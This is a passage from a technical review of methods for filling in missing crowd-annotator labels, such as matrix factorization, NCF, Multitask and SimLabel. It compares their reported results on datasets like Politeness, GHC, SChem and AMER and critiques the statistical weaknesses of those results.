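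*On aggregating labels from multiple crowd workers to infer relevance of documents* (2012) also found EM more accurate than majority voting, especially when documents have few labels of uneven quality. Jung and Lease's documents had fewer than five labels each.

The tie between EM and the completed matrix is less surprising than it looks. Averaging the predictions of all $R$ workers for document $i$ gives

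$$\frac1R\sum_{j=1}^{R}u_j\cdot v_i=\bar u\cdot v_i,$$

which is the prediction for one imaginary worker with average factors $\bar u$. So the 762 votes contain little more than a single prediction, and the document's factors $v_i$ come from the few people who actually judged it. Completing the matrix probably helped because it interpreted those few labels in the light of each worker's other judgements, and EM does that too.

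The table compares the methods. Jung and Lease report accuracy and the share of irrelevant documents that each method recognized. The share of relevant documents recognized follows from these two numbers because the test set is evenly split.

| Labels | How the votes count | Accuracy | Relevant documents recognized | Irrelevant documents recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | equally | 0.603 | 87% | 33% |
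| Real | by EM | 0.644 | 87% | 42% |
| Completed | equally | 0.643 | 85% | 44% |
| Real | by accuracy | 0.642 | 38% | 90% |
| Real | by accuracy, inaccurate workers removed | 0.750 | 65% | 85% |
| Completed | by accuracy, inaccurate workers removed | 0.673 | 80% | 54% |

The crowd said "relevant" far too often, and most of the benefit of completing the matrix came from correcting that habit.

For the last three rows, Jung and Lease used another 2,275 expert judgements to measure each worker's accuracy. Removing workers who were right less than about two thirds of the time helped far more than imputation had. It also reversed the ranking, with an accuracy of 0.750 for the real labels and 0.673 for the completed matrix. Jung and Lease call this surprising, but a likely reason is that they fitted the factorization to everyone's labels before removing the inaccurate workers. Those workers' mistakes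 had already influenced the documents' factors, and through them the predicted votes of the accurate workers. Removing the inaccurate workers first might have avoided this, but it would have left an even emptier matrix.

Jung and Lease's comparison of 0.673 against 0.642 doesn't support their claim that factorization does better when nobody filters the workers, because they had removed inaccurate workers from the completed version but not from the other.

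Filtering of this kind requires known correct answers. For politeness or offensiveness, no expert may be able to say which annotators are wrong, and removing the people who deviate most from the consensus would delete the minority opinions that individual labels are supposed to preserve. The tie with EM is more relevant to such data, but that comparison measures only how well a method finds one correct answer per item. It doesn't test whether the 762 completed columns resemble the labels those workers would have given.

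### Classifiers trained on completed data

Lowmanstone and colleagues tested predictions of individual annotators' labels as well as the majority label. They divided the items of a dataset into five folds. For each fold in turn, they hid its labels from the imputer, filled in the missing labels in the other four folds, trained a Multitask classifier on those four, and tested it on the real labels in the hidden fold. If the imputer had seen the test labels, it could have passed information about them to the classifier through the labels it filled in.

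Lowmanstone and colleagues compared three versions of the training data: the original labels with their gaps, a version completed by NCF, and a version completed by another Multitask model. For the last version, their released code runs Multitask once and then trains it again on its own output. Both imputers filled every gap, however uncertain the prediction, whereas *SimLabel* (2025) fills gaps during training and only when its confidence passes a threshold.

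The scores are weighted F1, which is the average of each label's F1, weighted by how common the label is. The number after each ± is the standard deviation across the five folds.

| Dataset | Target | Original labels | Completed by Multitask | Completed by NCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | individual | 0.33 ± 0.004 | 0.31 ± 0.007 | 0.18 ± 0.005 |
| Politeness | majority | 0.38 ± 0.019 | 0.34 ± 0.016 | 0.22 ± 0.007 |
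| GHC | individual | 0.89 ± 0.003 | 0.89 ± 0.009 | 0.88 ± 0.013 |
| GHC | majority | 0.919 ± 0.004 | 0.915 ± 0.009 | 0.912 ± 0.010 |
| SChem | individual | 0.53 ± 0.009 | 0.52 ± 0.006 | 0.52 ± 0.014 |
| SChem | majority | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0.611 |

Completing the data never raised a score. On Politeness, NCF cut both scores by more than 40%, a loss many times larger than the variation between folds. Multitask's losses of 0.02 and 0.04 are much smaller but probably real. On GHC and SChem, the differences are about 0.01 or less, small enough that the choice of folds could explain them.

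The SChem majority scores are somewhat suspicious because all three are identical to three decimals. Their printed standard deviations are also identical, at 0.91, which is impossible for scores between 0 and 1 and must be a misprint. The three classifiers may have made the same majority predictions, perhaps by giving every statement the same rating. If one rating were the majority label for 73% of the statements, always predicting it would give a weighted F1 of about 0.61. SChem has only 400 statements, so the classifiers may well have learned little else. In that case, the majority test on SChem couldn't have detected any harm or benefit from imputation.

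Some of the loss on majority labels might come from how the classifiers are tested. The majority of five Politeness raters is a poor guide to what all 219 annotators would say, so a classifier could be penalized for correctly predicting the larger group's view. This cannot explain the fall from 0.33 to 0.18 on individual labels, because each of those predictions is compared with what that same person said.

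### Where the losses fall

Lowmanstone and colleagues also divided the items by how much the original annotators disagreed and scored the individual predictions in each group.

| Dataset | Disagreement | Items | Original labels | Completed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | low | 1,306 | 0.481 | 0.352 |
| Politeness | medium | 2,267 | 0.293 | 0.203 |
| Politeness | high | 762 | 0.193 | 0.121 |
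| GHC | low | 20,344 | 0.965 | 0.968 |
| GHC | medium | 814 | 0.721 | 0.654 |
| GHC | high | 6,392 | 0.717 | 0.654 |
| SChem | low | 133 | 0.608 | 0.604 |
| SChem | medium | 137 | 0.590 | 0.581 |
| SChem | high | 130 | 0.404 | 0.394 |

On GHC, imputation lowered the classifier's score by more than 0.06 on items with medium or high disagreement. The overall score barely changed because 74% of the items had low disagreement, and on those the classifier did very slightly better with the completed labels. When nearly everyone considers a post harmless, an imputer that fills in "not hate speech" for the remaining annotators is usually right, but on a contested post it has to predict who would object. Developers who train on individual labels to represent disagreement care most about the contested posts, and they might miss this loss if they checked only the overall score.

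On Politeness, the absolute loss is largest for items with low disagreement, but the relative loss grows from 27% for those items to 37% for items with high disagreement. On SChem, the loss is at most 0.01 in any group, much less than the variation between folds.

The paper doesn't name the imputer used for this breakdown. The Politeness scores average about 0.23, between the 0.18 for NCF and the 0.31 for Multitask, so they don't show which one it was.

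### Does the share of real labels explain the harm?

After completion, about 50% of the labels in SChem are real, 19% in GHC and 2% in Politeness, and the losses grow as that share falls. We would expect this if imputed labels are worse than real ones and all labels count equally in training. On Politeness, the output layer for an average annotator was trained on about 79 real labels and 3,390 imputed ones.

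In theory, imputation can help most where real labels are scarce, but only if the imputer's bias is small. NCF and Multitask had to learn from the same scarce labels they were supposed to supplement.

The share of real labels can't be the whole explanation, though. Real labels make up 2% of Politeness whichever imputer fills the gaps, yet NCF lowered the classifier's score on individual labels by 0.15 and Multitask lowered it by only 0.02. The share determines how much influence the imputer has, but the harm from that influence depends on the imputer's errors.

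The datasets also differ in their rating scales. GHC has two possible labels, SChem five and Politeness 25. Weighted F1 gives no credit for a near miss, so filling in 12 when the annotator would have said 13 is scored the same as filling in 1. Politeness has both the fewest real labels and the scale on which an imputer is least likely to be exactly right, and three datasets are too few to separate the two effects.

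Lowmanstone and colleagues could have run a better test with SChem5Labels, which uses the same question and five-point scale as SChem but has real labels in only about 5% of its cells. If a classifier trained on the completed version did much worse than one trained on the original, the scale could not explain the difference. They completed this dataset but reported training results only for the three datasets in the table. Another option would be to delete most of SChem's labels at random and repeat the experiment at several levels of sparsity.

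### Why a lower held-out error gave a worse classifier

On Politeness, NCF predicted hidden labels better than Multitask did (RMSE of 3.69 against 4.41), but the classifier trained on NCF's labels was far worse (individual F1 of 0.18 against 0.31).

Expected squared error is lowest when the prediction is the average of the possible labels, as shown earlier. Expected absolute error is lowest at the median, as Singh and colleagues note, and expected exact-match accuracy is highest at the most probable label.

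On a fine scale, these can be very close together and still give opposite results. Suppose an annotator rates a certain kind of request 5 with probability 30%, 13 with probability 40%, and 17 with probability 30%. The average is 11.8, which rounds to 12.

| Label filled in | RMSE | Chance of an exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.75 | 0% |
| 13 | 4.90 | 40% |

An imputer that fills in 12 for this annotator has the lowest RMSE, but 12 never matches the annotator's real label. A classifier trained on the imputed data learns to predict 12 for this annotator, and every such prediction is wrong when tested on real labels.

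NCF's output on Politeness fits this explanation. In two of the completed rows that the paper prints, more than 80% of the labels fall on five neighbouring scores near the middle of the scale. When discussing a later experiment, Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that NCF filled Politeness with labels unlikely to occur in the real data. Multitask instead fills in the most probable of the 25 scores. It tends to repeat scores that the annotator has used, although its wrong predictions are sometimes far from the correct score.

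Multitask's imputed labels were also easier for the final classifier to learn. They came from a model with the same design, trained on the same texts and real labels, so the classifier only had to reproduce predictions it could have made anyway. Training on them could therefore do little harm and, by the earlier argument about self-training, little good. NCF's labels, by contrast, reflected patterns in the table that the text may not explain at all.

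NCF's settings were chosen by training error, but this poor tuning doesn't explain the reversal. The RMSE of 3.69 was measured on hidden labels with settings chosen the same way, so it already includes any harm from overfitting. Better tuning could well have made NCF's labels less harmful, though, so the result may not apply to other forms of matrix factorization or to a better-tuned NCF.

The other datasets add little evidence. On GHC, Multitask had the lower held-out error, and its classifier was level or slightly ahead. GHC has only two labels, so there is no middle value to fill in, and for predictions of 0 or 1 the squared RMSE is the error rate. On SChem, NCF had the lower error but the classifiers tied. Across the three datasets, the imputer with the lower held-out RMSE was the better choice once, the worse choice once, and no different once.

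Lowmanstone and colleagues left kernel factorization out of the training test because its RMSE was higher than NCF's on every dataset. That choice is open to question. On Politeness, kernel factorization's RMSE was 4.39, almost the same as Multitask's, so it might have done less harm than NCF.

It is safer to score an imputer according to how its predictions will be used. Sorensen and Choi (2025) did something similar in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, their winning entry in the competition on learning from disagreement described earlier. Their model predicts a probability for every label. They submitted the most probable label for datasets scored by error rate and the median for datasets scored by distance. An imputer that keeps the probabilities can be adapted to either use. The most reliable test is still to train the classifier on the completed data and check it against held-out real labels,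 with separate scores for contested items.

### Two later designs that report gains

Completing the dataset first can work. *L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) fills in sparse data without NCF's convergence on typical values. Its system helps a person classify images or texts by combining the person's answer with a model's, and it has to work for new users.

The method first groups annotators who make similar mistakes. For each group, it counts how often members gave label $n$ to items whose consensus label is $c$, and stores the shares in a matrix $T(c,n)$. It then draws new labels at random in proportion to those shares. If members of a group call 30% of the horses deer, about 30% of the labels drawn for that group on horse pictures will be "deer". Always choosing the most probable label would erase this pattern.

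Pitawela and colleagues report that the system was more accurate than the individual annotators and than leading competing methods on five datasets. This compares whole systems, so it doesn't show how much the drawn labels contributed. The task differs from Lowmanstone and colleagues' in two ways. First, each item has one correct label, and departures from it count as errors. Second, the drawn labels serve mainly as inputs. The model receives a simulated human answer and learns to output the consensus label. A second part of the loss uses the drawn labels as targets, but only after passing the model's prediction through the group's error pattern. The research on missing inputs found that mistakes in an imputed input are less dangerous than mistakes in a target.

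The method also excludes from the grouping any annotator with fewer than 20 labels in any class, so on a ten-class dataset each annotator needs at least 200 labels. Most annotators in sparse matrices would have too few labels to be included.

The other gain concerns preferences between responses. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) use at most 500 labelled pairs to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input, to recognize the preferred response. The probe then labels more than 50,000 further pairs, and the language model trains on those. Models trained this way consistently did better than models trained only on the small human-labelled set. In most settings they were also competitive with baselines trained on 50 to 100 times as many labelled pairs.

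Three differences from the 2023 experiment could explain the opposite result. First, the probe draws on what a language model learned from its pretraining text, whereas NCF had only the table of labels. Galatolo and Beloucif found that preferred and rejected responses already form distinct clusters in the language model's representations. Second, the probe labelled tens of thousands of pairs that direct training on the labelled set would not have used. Completing an existing matrix adds no new texts, and the Politeness classifier already had every training request, with five real labels for each. Third, the probe learns one set of preferences at a time, so it never has to predict how one of 219 people would differ from the rest.

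### Imputed examples in prompts

Besides being used for training, imputed labels can be used as examples in a language model's prompt, which might help with annotators who have very few real labels. Lowmanstone and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT, using the 2023 GPT-3.5 model.

They selected the 30 annotators with the fewest labels in each dataset and held out one label per person for ChatGPT to predict. The prompt contained up to 30 of the person's real labels, 30 labels imputed by NCF for other items, or both. The table gives the weighted F1.

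| Dataset | Real examples | Imputed examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| GHC | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| SChem | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| SChem5Labels | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| SBIC | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Sentiment | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Imputed examples did better than real ones on five of the six datasets. Lowmanstone and colleagues think this is because there were more of them, since these annotators generally had far fewer than 30 real labels to show. Politeness is again the exception. They suggest that NCF imputed unlikely scores for it, which led ChatGPT to predict unlikely scores too.

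Each accuracy figure is based on only about 30 predictions, so one more correct answer raises it by more than three points. The gains on GHC, SChem and SBIC are no larger than that, and only SChem5Labels and Sentiment have substantial gains. GHC is also a poor test of what imputation does for annotators with few labels, because it has only 18 annotators, averaging about 5,000 labels each.

The scores are also the best from several versions of the prompt. If ten prompts each had 50% accuracy and made independent errors, the best of them would on average get about 64% of 30 answers right. Real prompts tend to make the same errors, so the inflation is probably smaller, but it could easily exceed a gain of 0.03. Two of the three prompts that the paper prints for the real-label condition contain only a description of the dataset and the item to be labelled, with no examples.

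A follow-up test with very active annotators raises further doubts. These annotators had enough real labels for Lowmanstone and colleagues to replace the imputed labels with real ones in the prompt written for imputed examples. This changed F1 by less than 0.04 on five of the six datasets. On Sentiment, for example, F1 was 0.50 with imputed labels and 0.51 with real ones. The exception was Politeness, where real labels raised F1 from 0.09 to 0.21.

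Yet the prompt written for real examples scored only 0.06 to 0.14 on Sentiment, even though it also contained real labels from active annotators. On SChem it scored 0.36, while real labels in the other prompt scored 0.60. Something about the prompt's design therefore mattered much more than whether the labels were real. The number of examples probably doesn't explain the difference, because active annotators could supply 30 in either case.

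Lowmanstone and colleagues checked part of this by swapping the text that introduces the examples. For the least active annotators, imputed examples still did better than real ones on the same five datasets, which is evidence that the introduction alone doesn't explain the result. But the swap also raised the Sentiment score for real examples from 0.06 to 0.31. Since changing the introduction can affect a score that much, a lead of 0.29 on 30 predictions is weak evidence that imputed labels carry useful information about a person. ChatGPT may have learned from them only how the scale works and which ratings are common.

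Three other prompting tests found no reliable benefit:

- GPT-3 saw four of an annotator's labels plus the soft label for the target item. It was equally accurate with the original soft label and the NCF-completed one: 83% on GHC, 77% on SBIC and 50% on SChem.
- ChatGPT saw examples from three annotators and had to predict the label of one of them. Imputed examples lowered the F1 from 0.65 to 0.59 on SBIC and from 0.43 to 0.31 on SChem.
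- ChatGPT predicted soft labels after seeing others as examples. Imputed examples made the predictions worse on GHC and SChem and better on SBIC, but the scores varied so much between items that none of these differences means much.

One of the printed prompts suggests why the second test went badly. It lists four imputed labels for each of three SChem annotators, and the first two annotators have identical labels (2, 3, 3 and 3). Nothing else in the prompt distinguishes these two people, so ChatGPT had no basis for predicting where they would differ. This is an example of the loss of variance described in the previous section.

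### Newer evidence on learning a person from a few labels

The models in these tests are now several generations old. More recent systems better show how much a few examples of a person's labels help, although these systems use real labels rather than imputed ones.

Sorensen and Choi's winning system fine-tunes a 12-billion-parameter language model and fills its prompt with as many of the annotator's labels as fit. To measure how much these labels help, they repeated the test with one example per annotator. The last column gives the error from always predicting the most frequent label.

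| Dataset | Judgement | Examples in the full prompt | Error, full prompt | Error, one example | Error, most frequent label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPICo | irony | 16 | 0.289 | 0.305 | 0.316 |
| CSC | sarcasm, 1 to 6 | 29 | 0.156 | 0.185 | 0.239 |
| Paraphrase | same meaning, −5 to 5 | 35 | 0.119 | 0.216 | 0.362 |
| VariErr NLI | inference | 29 | 0.270 | 0.321 | 0.345 |

The error is the share of wrong answers for irony and inference, and the average distance from the true rating, as a fraction of the scale, for the other two datasets. More examples reduced the error on all four datasets, and each improvement was statistically significant. The improvement on irony is the smallest but the best supported, with almost 19,000 test labels from 506 people. The paraphrase and inference data come from only four annotators each, and their examples include written explanations as well as labels.

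Ignatev and colleagues, who came second, used ten real examples per annotator and no fine-tuning. GPT-4o did better than the most-frequent-label baseline on all four datasets. GPT-4o and the other models picked up personal habits. For example, one paraphrase annotator often used 0, and the models predicted it for that annotator but never for two others who rarely used it. The models also often predicted that annotators would all agree on items that looked simple but had divided them. A language model used as an imputer could therefore remove disagreement much as NCF did, even if it imitates individual habits well.

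An annotator's own labels seem hard to replace. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on five datasets, including the Sentiment data that Lowmanstone and colleagues used. Giving the model an identifier for each annotator greatly improved its predictions of how those annotators would label new texts, even though the average Sentiment annotator had given only 41 labels. For annotators who were not in the training data, adding an identifier or their age, gender, race and education did not improve predictions over using the text alone.

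Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, likewise found that language models can learn how particular annotators label and explain their choices, but with only four annotators per task. Other results are less encouraging. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) found that language models could not reliably predict users' satisfaction with an AI research assistant, and that giving them three or six examples instead of none didn't help. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) found that some people are much harder to simulate than others, depending on how often they choose the neutral option and how far they diverge from the consensus. It argues that final labels alone don't provide enough information to simulate someone.

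Other researchers have added generated material about a person, which is closer to the 2023 idea. *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews* (2025) had a model summarize each user's tastes and then predict that user's ratings. The summaries were less useful than the user's own reviews. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) builds a description of a user from as few as 5 to 15 real choices. It asks a language model to explain and predict each choice, and discards the explanations that led to a wrong prediction. NCF's imputed labels were not checked this way before they were added to ChatGPT's prompt.

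None of this work repeats the 2023 test, so it is still unknown whether imputed examples help with the least active annotators. More real examples of a person's labels usually improve predictions for that person, so that part of the idea has held up. A good test of the rest would be to add imputed labels to Sorensen and Choi's one-example prompt and measure how much of the gap to the full prompt they close.

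## Experiments that fill in labels while the classifier trains

Lowmanstone and colleagues filled every gap before training began, so the imputer's mistakes stayed in the data throughout. The alternative is to update the filled-in labels as the models that predict them improve. *SimLabel* (preprint April 2025, AAAI proceedings March 2026) takes this approach and reports gains on every dataset tested.

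### How SimLabel fills a gap

SimLabel trains one model per annotator. For each item, such as a video clip, annotator $k$'s model gives a probability $\hat p_k(l)$ to each label $l$. If the annotator labelled the item, the model trains on that label with cross-entropy loss. If not, SimLabel builds a substitute target from the models of the annotators who did label it, whereas masked training would skip the item for that annotator.

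Those people count for more if they tend to agree with annotator $k$. *SimLabel* measures this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two annotators for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of the items they both labeled on which they agreed, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. If two people both call 90% of clips "neutral", they will agree on 82% by chance. Agreement of 82% then gives a kappa of 0, and 91% gives 0.5.

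The substitute target is a weighted average of the other models' predictions,

$$\bar p_k=\sum_{k'}w_{k',k}\,\hat p_{k'},$$

where the weights depend on kappa. The paper calls this a soft label, but it describes one person's likely answers, not the spread of answers in a group, so "soft target" is a clearer name. Suppose Chloe has not labelled a clip, her kappa is 0.6 with Ana and 0.2 with Ben, and the weights are proportional to kappa. (The paper doesn't specify how it turns kappa into weights.) Ana's model gives neutral, sad and happy probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and Ben's gives 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Chloe's soft target is then 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10.

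Training reduces the KL divergence between the prediction of Chloe's model and this target. A classifier trained on its own probabilities learns nothing, as shown earlier, but this target comes from other people's models and pulls Chloe's model towards those of the annotators who usually agree with her.

Some gaps also get a hard label. SimLabel scores its confidence in each soft target as

$$c=\max(\bar p_k)\left(1-\frac{H(\bar p_k)}{\log N}\right),$$

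where $N$ is the number of possible labels and $H$ is the entropy. The second factor is 1 if all the probability is on one label and 0 if it is spread evenly. If $c$ reaches a threshold, SimLabel writes the most probable label into the gap. The table uses three labels and a threshold of 0.6.

| Soft target | Entropy as a share of the maximum | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65, 0.25, 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.14 | left empty |
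| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.33 | left empty |
| 0.95, 0.025, 0.025 | 0.21 | 0.75 | filled |

The 0.6 threshold is stricter than it sounds. With eight labels, as in SimLabel's main experiments, the top label needs a probability of roughly 80% to 87% to reach it, depending on how the remaining probability is spread. If two equally weighted models are each certain of a different label, the confidence is only 0.33. Hard labels therefore go almost entirely to clips on which the other annotators' models agree.

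SimLabel then recalculates kappa with the new labels included. Each filled label follows the predictions of the other annotators' models, so it will usually raise the measured agreement between Chloe and those annotators, whether or not she would have agreed with them. According to the paper, the hard labels are meant to improve these agreement figures, not to remove bad targets. The algorithm also writes them into the dataset, which would make them ordinary training labels from then on, but the text leaves this unclear.

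### Gains over skipping the gaps

The developers collected a new dataset, AMER2, for their tests. Ten graduate students watched clips from films and television and chose one of eight labels for each, such as anger, worry or neutral. Each student labelled between 201 and 557 of the 2,311 clips. Overall, 21% of the possible student-clip pairs have a label, and a typical clip has two labels.

*QuMAB* (Zhang, Lian and colleagues) had already introduced two related datasets. AMER has 5,207 clips and 13 annotators. Ten of them each labelled about a fifth of the clips, and the other three each labelled nearly all of them. (*SimLabel* gives the average share of missing labels as 69.6%, but the 13 rates it lists average 61.6%.) STREET has 4,300 city photographs, which ten annotators rated for qualities such as happiness and safety. It has no missing labels, so *SimLabel* deleted some at random.

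The experiments tested SimLabel with three existing kinds of annotator model. PADL fits a normal distribution to each annotator's preferences, and MaDL learns which labels each annotator tends to confuse. The query-based model learns a list of numbers for each annotator that determines which parts of a clip matter most for that person's prediction. The table shows how often the models predicted an annotator's real label, averaged over annotators.

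| Dataset | Model | Gaps skipped | Soft targets | Soft targets and hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMER2 | PADL | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| AMER2 | MaDL | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| AMER2 | query-based | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| AMER | PADL | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| AMER | MaDL | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| AMER | query-based | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| AMER2, 40% of labels removed | PADL | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
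| AMER2, 40% of labels removed | MaDL | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| AMER2, 40% of labels removed | query-based | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

The gains grow as labels become scarcer. In the preprint of *SimLabel*, the full method gained five points on AMER2 with 20% of the labels removed and six or seven points with 30% removed. With 40% removed, the published gains are seven or eight points on AMER2 and three to nine on STREET.

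A threshold of 0.6 worked best of the four the team tried on AMER2. In the preprint, the best threshold ranged from 0.55 to 0.65 and tended to fall as more labels were missing.

Borrowing labels from similar annotators could make annotators look more alike than they are. The team checked this by comparing the pattern of agreement among predicted labels with that among real ones. Soft targets reduced the difference from 0.22 to 0.17 for the query-based model on AMER2, and from 0.34 to 0.31 for PADL. This is some evidence against the loss of variety that Lowmanstone and colleagues found, although more accurate predictions would tend to improve this measure anyway.

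### Signs of noise in the results

*SimLabel* doesn't report standard deviations or the number of runs per experiment. Its other results suggest that the typical two-point gain from adding hard labels on AMER2 may be within the noise.

With a threshold of 0.8, the three models' accuracy on AMER2 was 0.82, 0.83 and 0.86. The paper suggests that too few predictions passed the threshold to be useful. But if almost none pass, SimLabel is nearly the same as training on soft targets alone, which scored 0.84, 0.85 and 0.88. Either the few very confident labels that passed lowered accuracy, or accuracy varies by about two points between runs.

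Another test replaced kappa with the Pearson correlation, a poor fit for unordered categories. The scores fell to 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86, at most a point above those from skipping the missing labels. This loss removes nearly all of the gain from filling them in, though the paper describes it as minimal. The loss is also hard to explain, because a typical AMER2 clip starts with two labels, so the weights only determine how to mix two models' predictions.

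The results for 40% removal also changed a lot between the preprint and publication. On AMER2, the query-based model rose from 0.74 to 0.81 in the preprint and from 0.68 to 0.75 in the published paper. For MaDL on STREET's liveliness ratings, the two versions differ by 12 or 13 points. The full method still beat skipping in all 21 published comparisons at this removal rate, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

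Removing labels at random also makes the test favourable to SimLabel, because the removed labels are missing completely at random. The test cannot show how SimLabel would handle an annotator who skips upsetting clips.

### Gains for annotators with almost no gaps

The strangest results are for the three AMER annotators who labelled nearly everything, leaving only 20, 10 and 5 clips unlabelled. For the one with five gaps, accuracy rose from 0.35 to 0.50 with PADL, from 0.37 to 0.53 with MaDL and from 0.40 to 0.57 with the query-based model. Filling in five labels out of 5,207 cannot have caused these gains. With each model, these three annotators account for more than half of the total gain on AMER.

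The three annotators with almost no gaps had more room to improve, since the models started out much less accurate for them than for the ten with about 80% of their labels missing. The gains look more alike when measured as relative drops in error rate instead of points. PADL's error rate fell by 23% for the three and by 29% for the ten. But if SimLabel works by filling in missing labels, annotators with almost none missing should hardly benefit.

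On AMER2, too, annotators with more missing labels didn't gain more. The annotator with 201 labels gained about four points, averaged over the three models, the same as the eight annotators with 493 or more.

One possible cause is that the annotators' models share parts. In the query-based model, a shared attention layer connects all the annotators, and Zhang and colleagues found that average accuracy on AMER dropped from 0.84 to 0.73 without it. The nearly 42,000 labels filled in for the other ten annotators also train the shared layers. About three of the five labels on a typical AMER clip come from the three busy annotators, so the soft targets for everyone else largely repeat what the models predict for those three. Training on these targets could make the shared layers better at predicting the three busy annotators' labels. A 15-point gain from this would be surprising, though, because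 the shared layers had already trained on those annotators' real labels for the same clips.

Extra training is another possible explanation. On AMER2, filling every gap instead of skipping it gives the classifier almost five times as many targets per pass through the data. The preprint describes training for up to 200 passes and stopping when progress stalls, which makes an undertrained baseline less likely but doesn't rule it out.

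The baselines may also be a problem. For all 13 annotators and all three models, the AMER accuracies with missing labels skipped are identical to those Zhang and colleagues had published in *QuMAB*. The baselines for PADL and the query-based model with 40% of the labels removed from STREET and AMER also match those in *QuMAB*. A rerun with the same code and random seed could reproduce them exactly. If the team copied them instead, the effect of any change in code or settings between the two projects would be counted as part of the gain from filling in labels.

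Neither paper explains why the models predicted the three busiest annotators so poorly. These annotators had five times as many labels as the others, yet the query-based model predicted their labels correctly 40% to 61% of the time, compared with at least 92% for everyone else. Something other than the number of labels must strongly affect accuracy in AMER.

### Whether confident labels are useful labels

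An experiment on photographs of the sky shows why the amount of training matters. In *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification*, Bou Dagher, Bu-Dager and Zegarlinski (2026) trained a classifier on 1% to 40% of 10,000 labelled photographs. They then used it to label the rest, kept the predictions with a probability of at least 0.95, and continued training on both the real and the accepted labels.

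The accepted labels were 94.6% to 97.7% correct. With 100 real labels, extra training with the accepted labels raised accuracy from 0.635 to 0.646. A control model that started from the same point and had the same number of training updates, but used only the 100 real labels, reached 0.650. Across all six amounts of real data, the accuracy with accepted labels minus the control's accuracy ranged from −0.0065 to +0.0012.

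Accurate labels did so little because most were for easy photographs. Clear skies, which the classifier already recognized, were overrepresented among the accepted labels, and mixed skies, the hardest group, were underrepresented. SimLabel's hard labels probably favour easy clips too, since the other annotators' models have to agree. But SimLabel still trains on soft targets for the contested clips, and its targets contain information from other people, whereas the sky classifier had only its own predictions. Another difference is that each photograph in Bou Dagher and colleagues' study had one correct label.

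SimLabel created its artificial gaps by deleting real labels from STREET, so it could have checked for this problem directly by comparing the filled labels with the deleted ones. The main paper does not report how often they matched, or whether the matches were concentrated on photographs that everyone rated alike.

Training on filled cells without a confidence filter has also produced a large gain in predicting response times for web services. In *Self-Augmented Mixture-of-Experts for QoS Prediction*, Cai, Peng and colleagues (2026) predicted how quickly 5,825 services would respond to 339 users. They fitted a model to the measured times, used it to fill the matrix, and trained again with 40% of the eligible empty cells as extra targets. A version that used the filled matrix only as input had an average error of 0.424 with 2.5% of the matrix measured and 0.348 with 10% measured. Adding the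 extra targets reduced these errors to 0.292 and 0.285. Both versions trained for the same number of passes, and each figure is an average of four runs with a standard deviation below 0.01.

This result needs replication before anyone relies on it. Quadrupling the real data barely changed the final error, although it should have made the filled cells more accurate. A flat result like this could occur if real measurements for the chosen cells were accidentally used in training, and those cells came from the same pool as the test data. Cai and colleagues describe a method that uses only predictions, so this may not have happened. In addition, response times are measurements rather than opinions, so the model doesn't have to preserve anyone's disagreement.

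### Why SimLabel and the earlier experiments differ

The table sets SimLabel beside the two earlier experiments in which completed data sometimes did worse than real labels.

| | *SimLabel* | Lowmanstone and colleagues | Jung and Lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| What fills a gap | a soft target that changes during training, sometimes a hard label | one hard label, fixed before training | one predicted judgement, fixed before the vote |
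| Gaps with hard labels | only those above the confidence threshold | all | all, with real labels replaced too |
| What the imputer uses | the clip or photograph and the other annotators' models | the table (NCF) or the text (Multitask) | the table |
| Label scale | eight unordered emotions, or ratings from −3 to 3 | 2, 5 or 25 ordered points | relevance to a query |
| Share of real labels | 21% on AMER2, 38% on AMER | 50%, 19% and 2% | 0.6% |
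| Baseline | the same models with gaps skipped | the same classifier with gaps skipped | a vote on the real labels |
| Effect | four to six points better | no change to 15 points worse | better than a simple vote, worse once inaccurate workers were removed |

The share of real labels cannot explain the difference by itself. AMER2 has real labels in 21% of its cells and the hate-speech dataset GHC in 19%, yet the score on AMER2 rose by four or five points while the overall score on GHC barely changed. None of SimLabel's datasets is nearly as sparse as Politeness. Even with 40% of its labels removed, AMER2 still has real labels in about 13% of its cells.

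Soft targets probably help, because they can record that Chloe might say either "neutral" or "sad". But hard labels did no visible harm when SimLabel used them only in confident cases, and average accuracy rose by another one to four points in the results above. This suggests that the trouble in 2023 came partly from filling *every* gap with a hard label, even where the imputer was little better than guessing.

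The label scale also matters. On Politeness, NCF could fill in a middling score that the annotator would rarely give. Emotion labels such as anger and happiness have no middle value, so a blend of the two remains a pair of probabilities.

The choice of annotators may also have made SimLabel's task easier. Before labelling AMER2, candidates took a test on ten clips that five experts had all labelled the same way, and the team dropped those who failed. The remaining annotators were therefore more likely to agree with each other, which makes one person's labels a better predictor of another's.

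*SimLabel* also doesn't separate contested clips from easy ones, so its higher averages could hide a loss on the contested clips, as the overall score on GHC did.

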